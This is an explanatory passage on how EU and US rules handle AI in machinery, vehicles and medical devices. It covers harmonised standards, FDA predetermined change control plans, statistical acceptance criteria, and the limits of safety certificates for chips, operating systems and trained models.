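Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including ones for quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says the effect will depend on the content of these future acts. Ståhl and Romani call the period before those acts a limbo for workers. The gap is only partial, because from January 2027 the Machinery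 Regulation will still require safe control systems and, for the listed categories, assessment by a notified body.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars either. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts future technical rules for motor vehicles. Car makers will therefore meet them gradually, through vehicle regulations.

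A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to delay improvements. Retraining a network to detect dark coats could count as a significant change, but the amended EU text leaves this unclear.

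Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether a standard reflects the law. Once the Official Journal lists the standard, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
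| EN 18286 | Quality management | In effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft submitted for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft submitted for comment in May 2026, publication listed for January 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to the Commission's October decision. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* are drafts.

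EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work and sets no requirements for a model's accuracy or robustness, so complying with it alone does not qualify a manufacturer for the self-assessment route described above. Machinery manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards until they have their own. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission envisages a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery.

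### Updating a medical device after clearance

Medical regulators have gone furthest in allowing planned changes to a model. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes by whether a failure could cause no injury, a non-serious injury, or serious injury or death. Software that could cause more serious harm requires more detailed design and verification. Developers must record each change request, assess its effect on safety, approve it, repeat the affected tests and track the released version.

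This procedure was designed for conventional software, where changing one function leaves most of the code unchanged. But after retraining a model, developers must repeat all its tests. IEC 62304 also does not determine whether a regulator must review the new version.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain agreement to specified changes in advance. It has three parts:

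- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on scans from new hospitals;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The manufacturer can release an update without another submission if it stays within the plan and passes its tests. The plan does not cover updates that fail a test or change the intended use. The weights can therefore stay fixed between releases, and each release has its own evidence.

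Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was one of the first devices with such a plan. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It assesses the quality of the current picture, suggests how to move the probe and records a view when the quality is good enough. Under an agreed protocol, the developer can improve the algorithm without changing the device's purpose.

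The acceptance criteria matter most, and small tests can make them weaker than they look. Suppose a plan for a similar device requires usable pictures from at least 95% of patients, and the retrained version succeeds with 240 of 250. The measured rate is 96%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is only about 93%. A careful plan therefore applies the required minimum to the lower bound. It also keeps the test patients out of every round of retraining.

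Caption Guidance is an easier case than an emergency brake because a clinician sees the images and can repeat the scan. The National Academies note that medical imaging tools commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, whereas many safety-critical systems must work without human intervention.

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The EU also defines a substantial modification of a machine as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The machine must still meet the safety requirements after a planned update.

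### Statistical evidence and what certificates cover

In October 2026, TÜV SÜD, a German certification company and notified body for machinery, announced that it would recognise test evidence from QuantPi, a company that grew out of a German research centre for information security. QuantPi's platform tests an AI system from outside and reports the system's performance with confidence limits. Manufacturers can submit the results as part of a conformity assessment, initially for robots and other industrial applications.

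Confidence limits are clearly better than an accuracy score alone, and a notified body's willingness to consider them gives manufacturers a more predictable route to certification. But recognising this type of evidence does not amount to approving a product, and the announcement names no certified machine and gives no acceptable failure rate. QuantPi says its quality management is aligned with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, but alignment is weaker than accreditation by an independent body.

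The platform needs no access to the model's weights or training data. This protects trade secrets, but it means that QuantPi cannot check whether the test pictures were used in training. The manufacturer has to prove separately that they were not. Testing the model from outside still requires large samples.

QuantPi sells the tests and TÜV SÜD sells the assessments, so both companies have a commercial interest in the partnership, which their announcement presents as the answer to a shortage of evidence. Their claims may still be correct, but an independent assessor should be able to examine the test conditions and repeat the calculations.

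Product announcements often mention a safety certificate without making clear which part of the product it covers.

| Subject of the certificate | What the assessor examines | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Protection against hardware faults, and the design process | Codasip L739 processor, up to ASIL D | Whether the software gives correct answers |
| Operating system | Its code, scheduling and separation of programs | QNX OS for Safety | Whether a program running on it is correct |
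| Management system | The company's procedures and responsibilities | ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management | The error rate of any particular model |
| Trained model | Evidence for one version under stated conditions | An assessment that uses statistical test results | Other versions and other conditions |

Cox (2025) reports in *Codasip Secures TÜV SÜD Functional Safety Approval for L735 (ASIL-B) and L739* that TÜV SÜD issued the processor certificates. TÜV SÜD's name can therefore appear on both a chip certificate and an assessment of a model, although the two are based on entirely different evidence.

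A camera for automatic braking could run on an ASIL D chip with a certified operating system, come from a company with a certified management system, and still miss 5% of pedestrians in dark coats without invalidating any of the three certificates. To assess that risk, a buyer has to ask for the model's version, the test conditions, the measured miss rate and its confidence limit.
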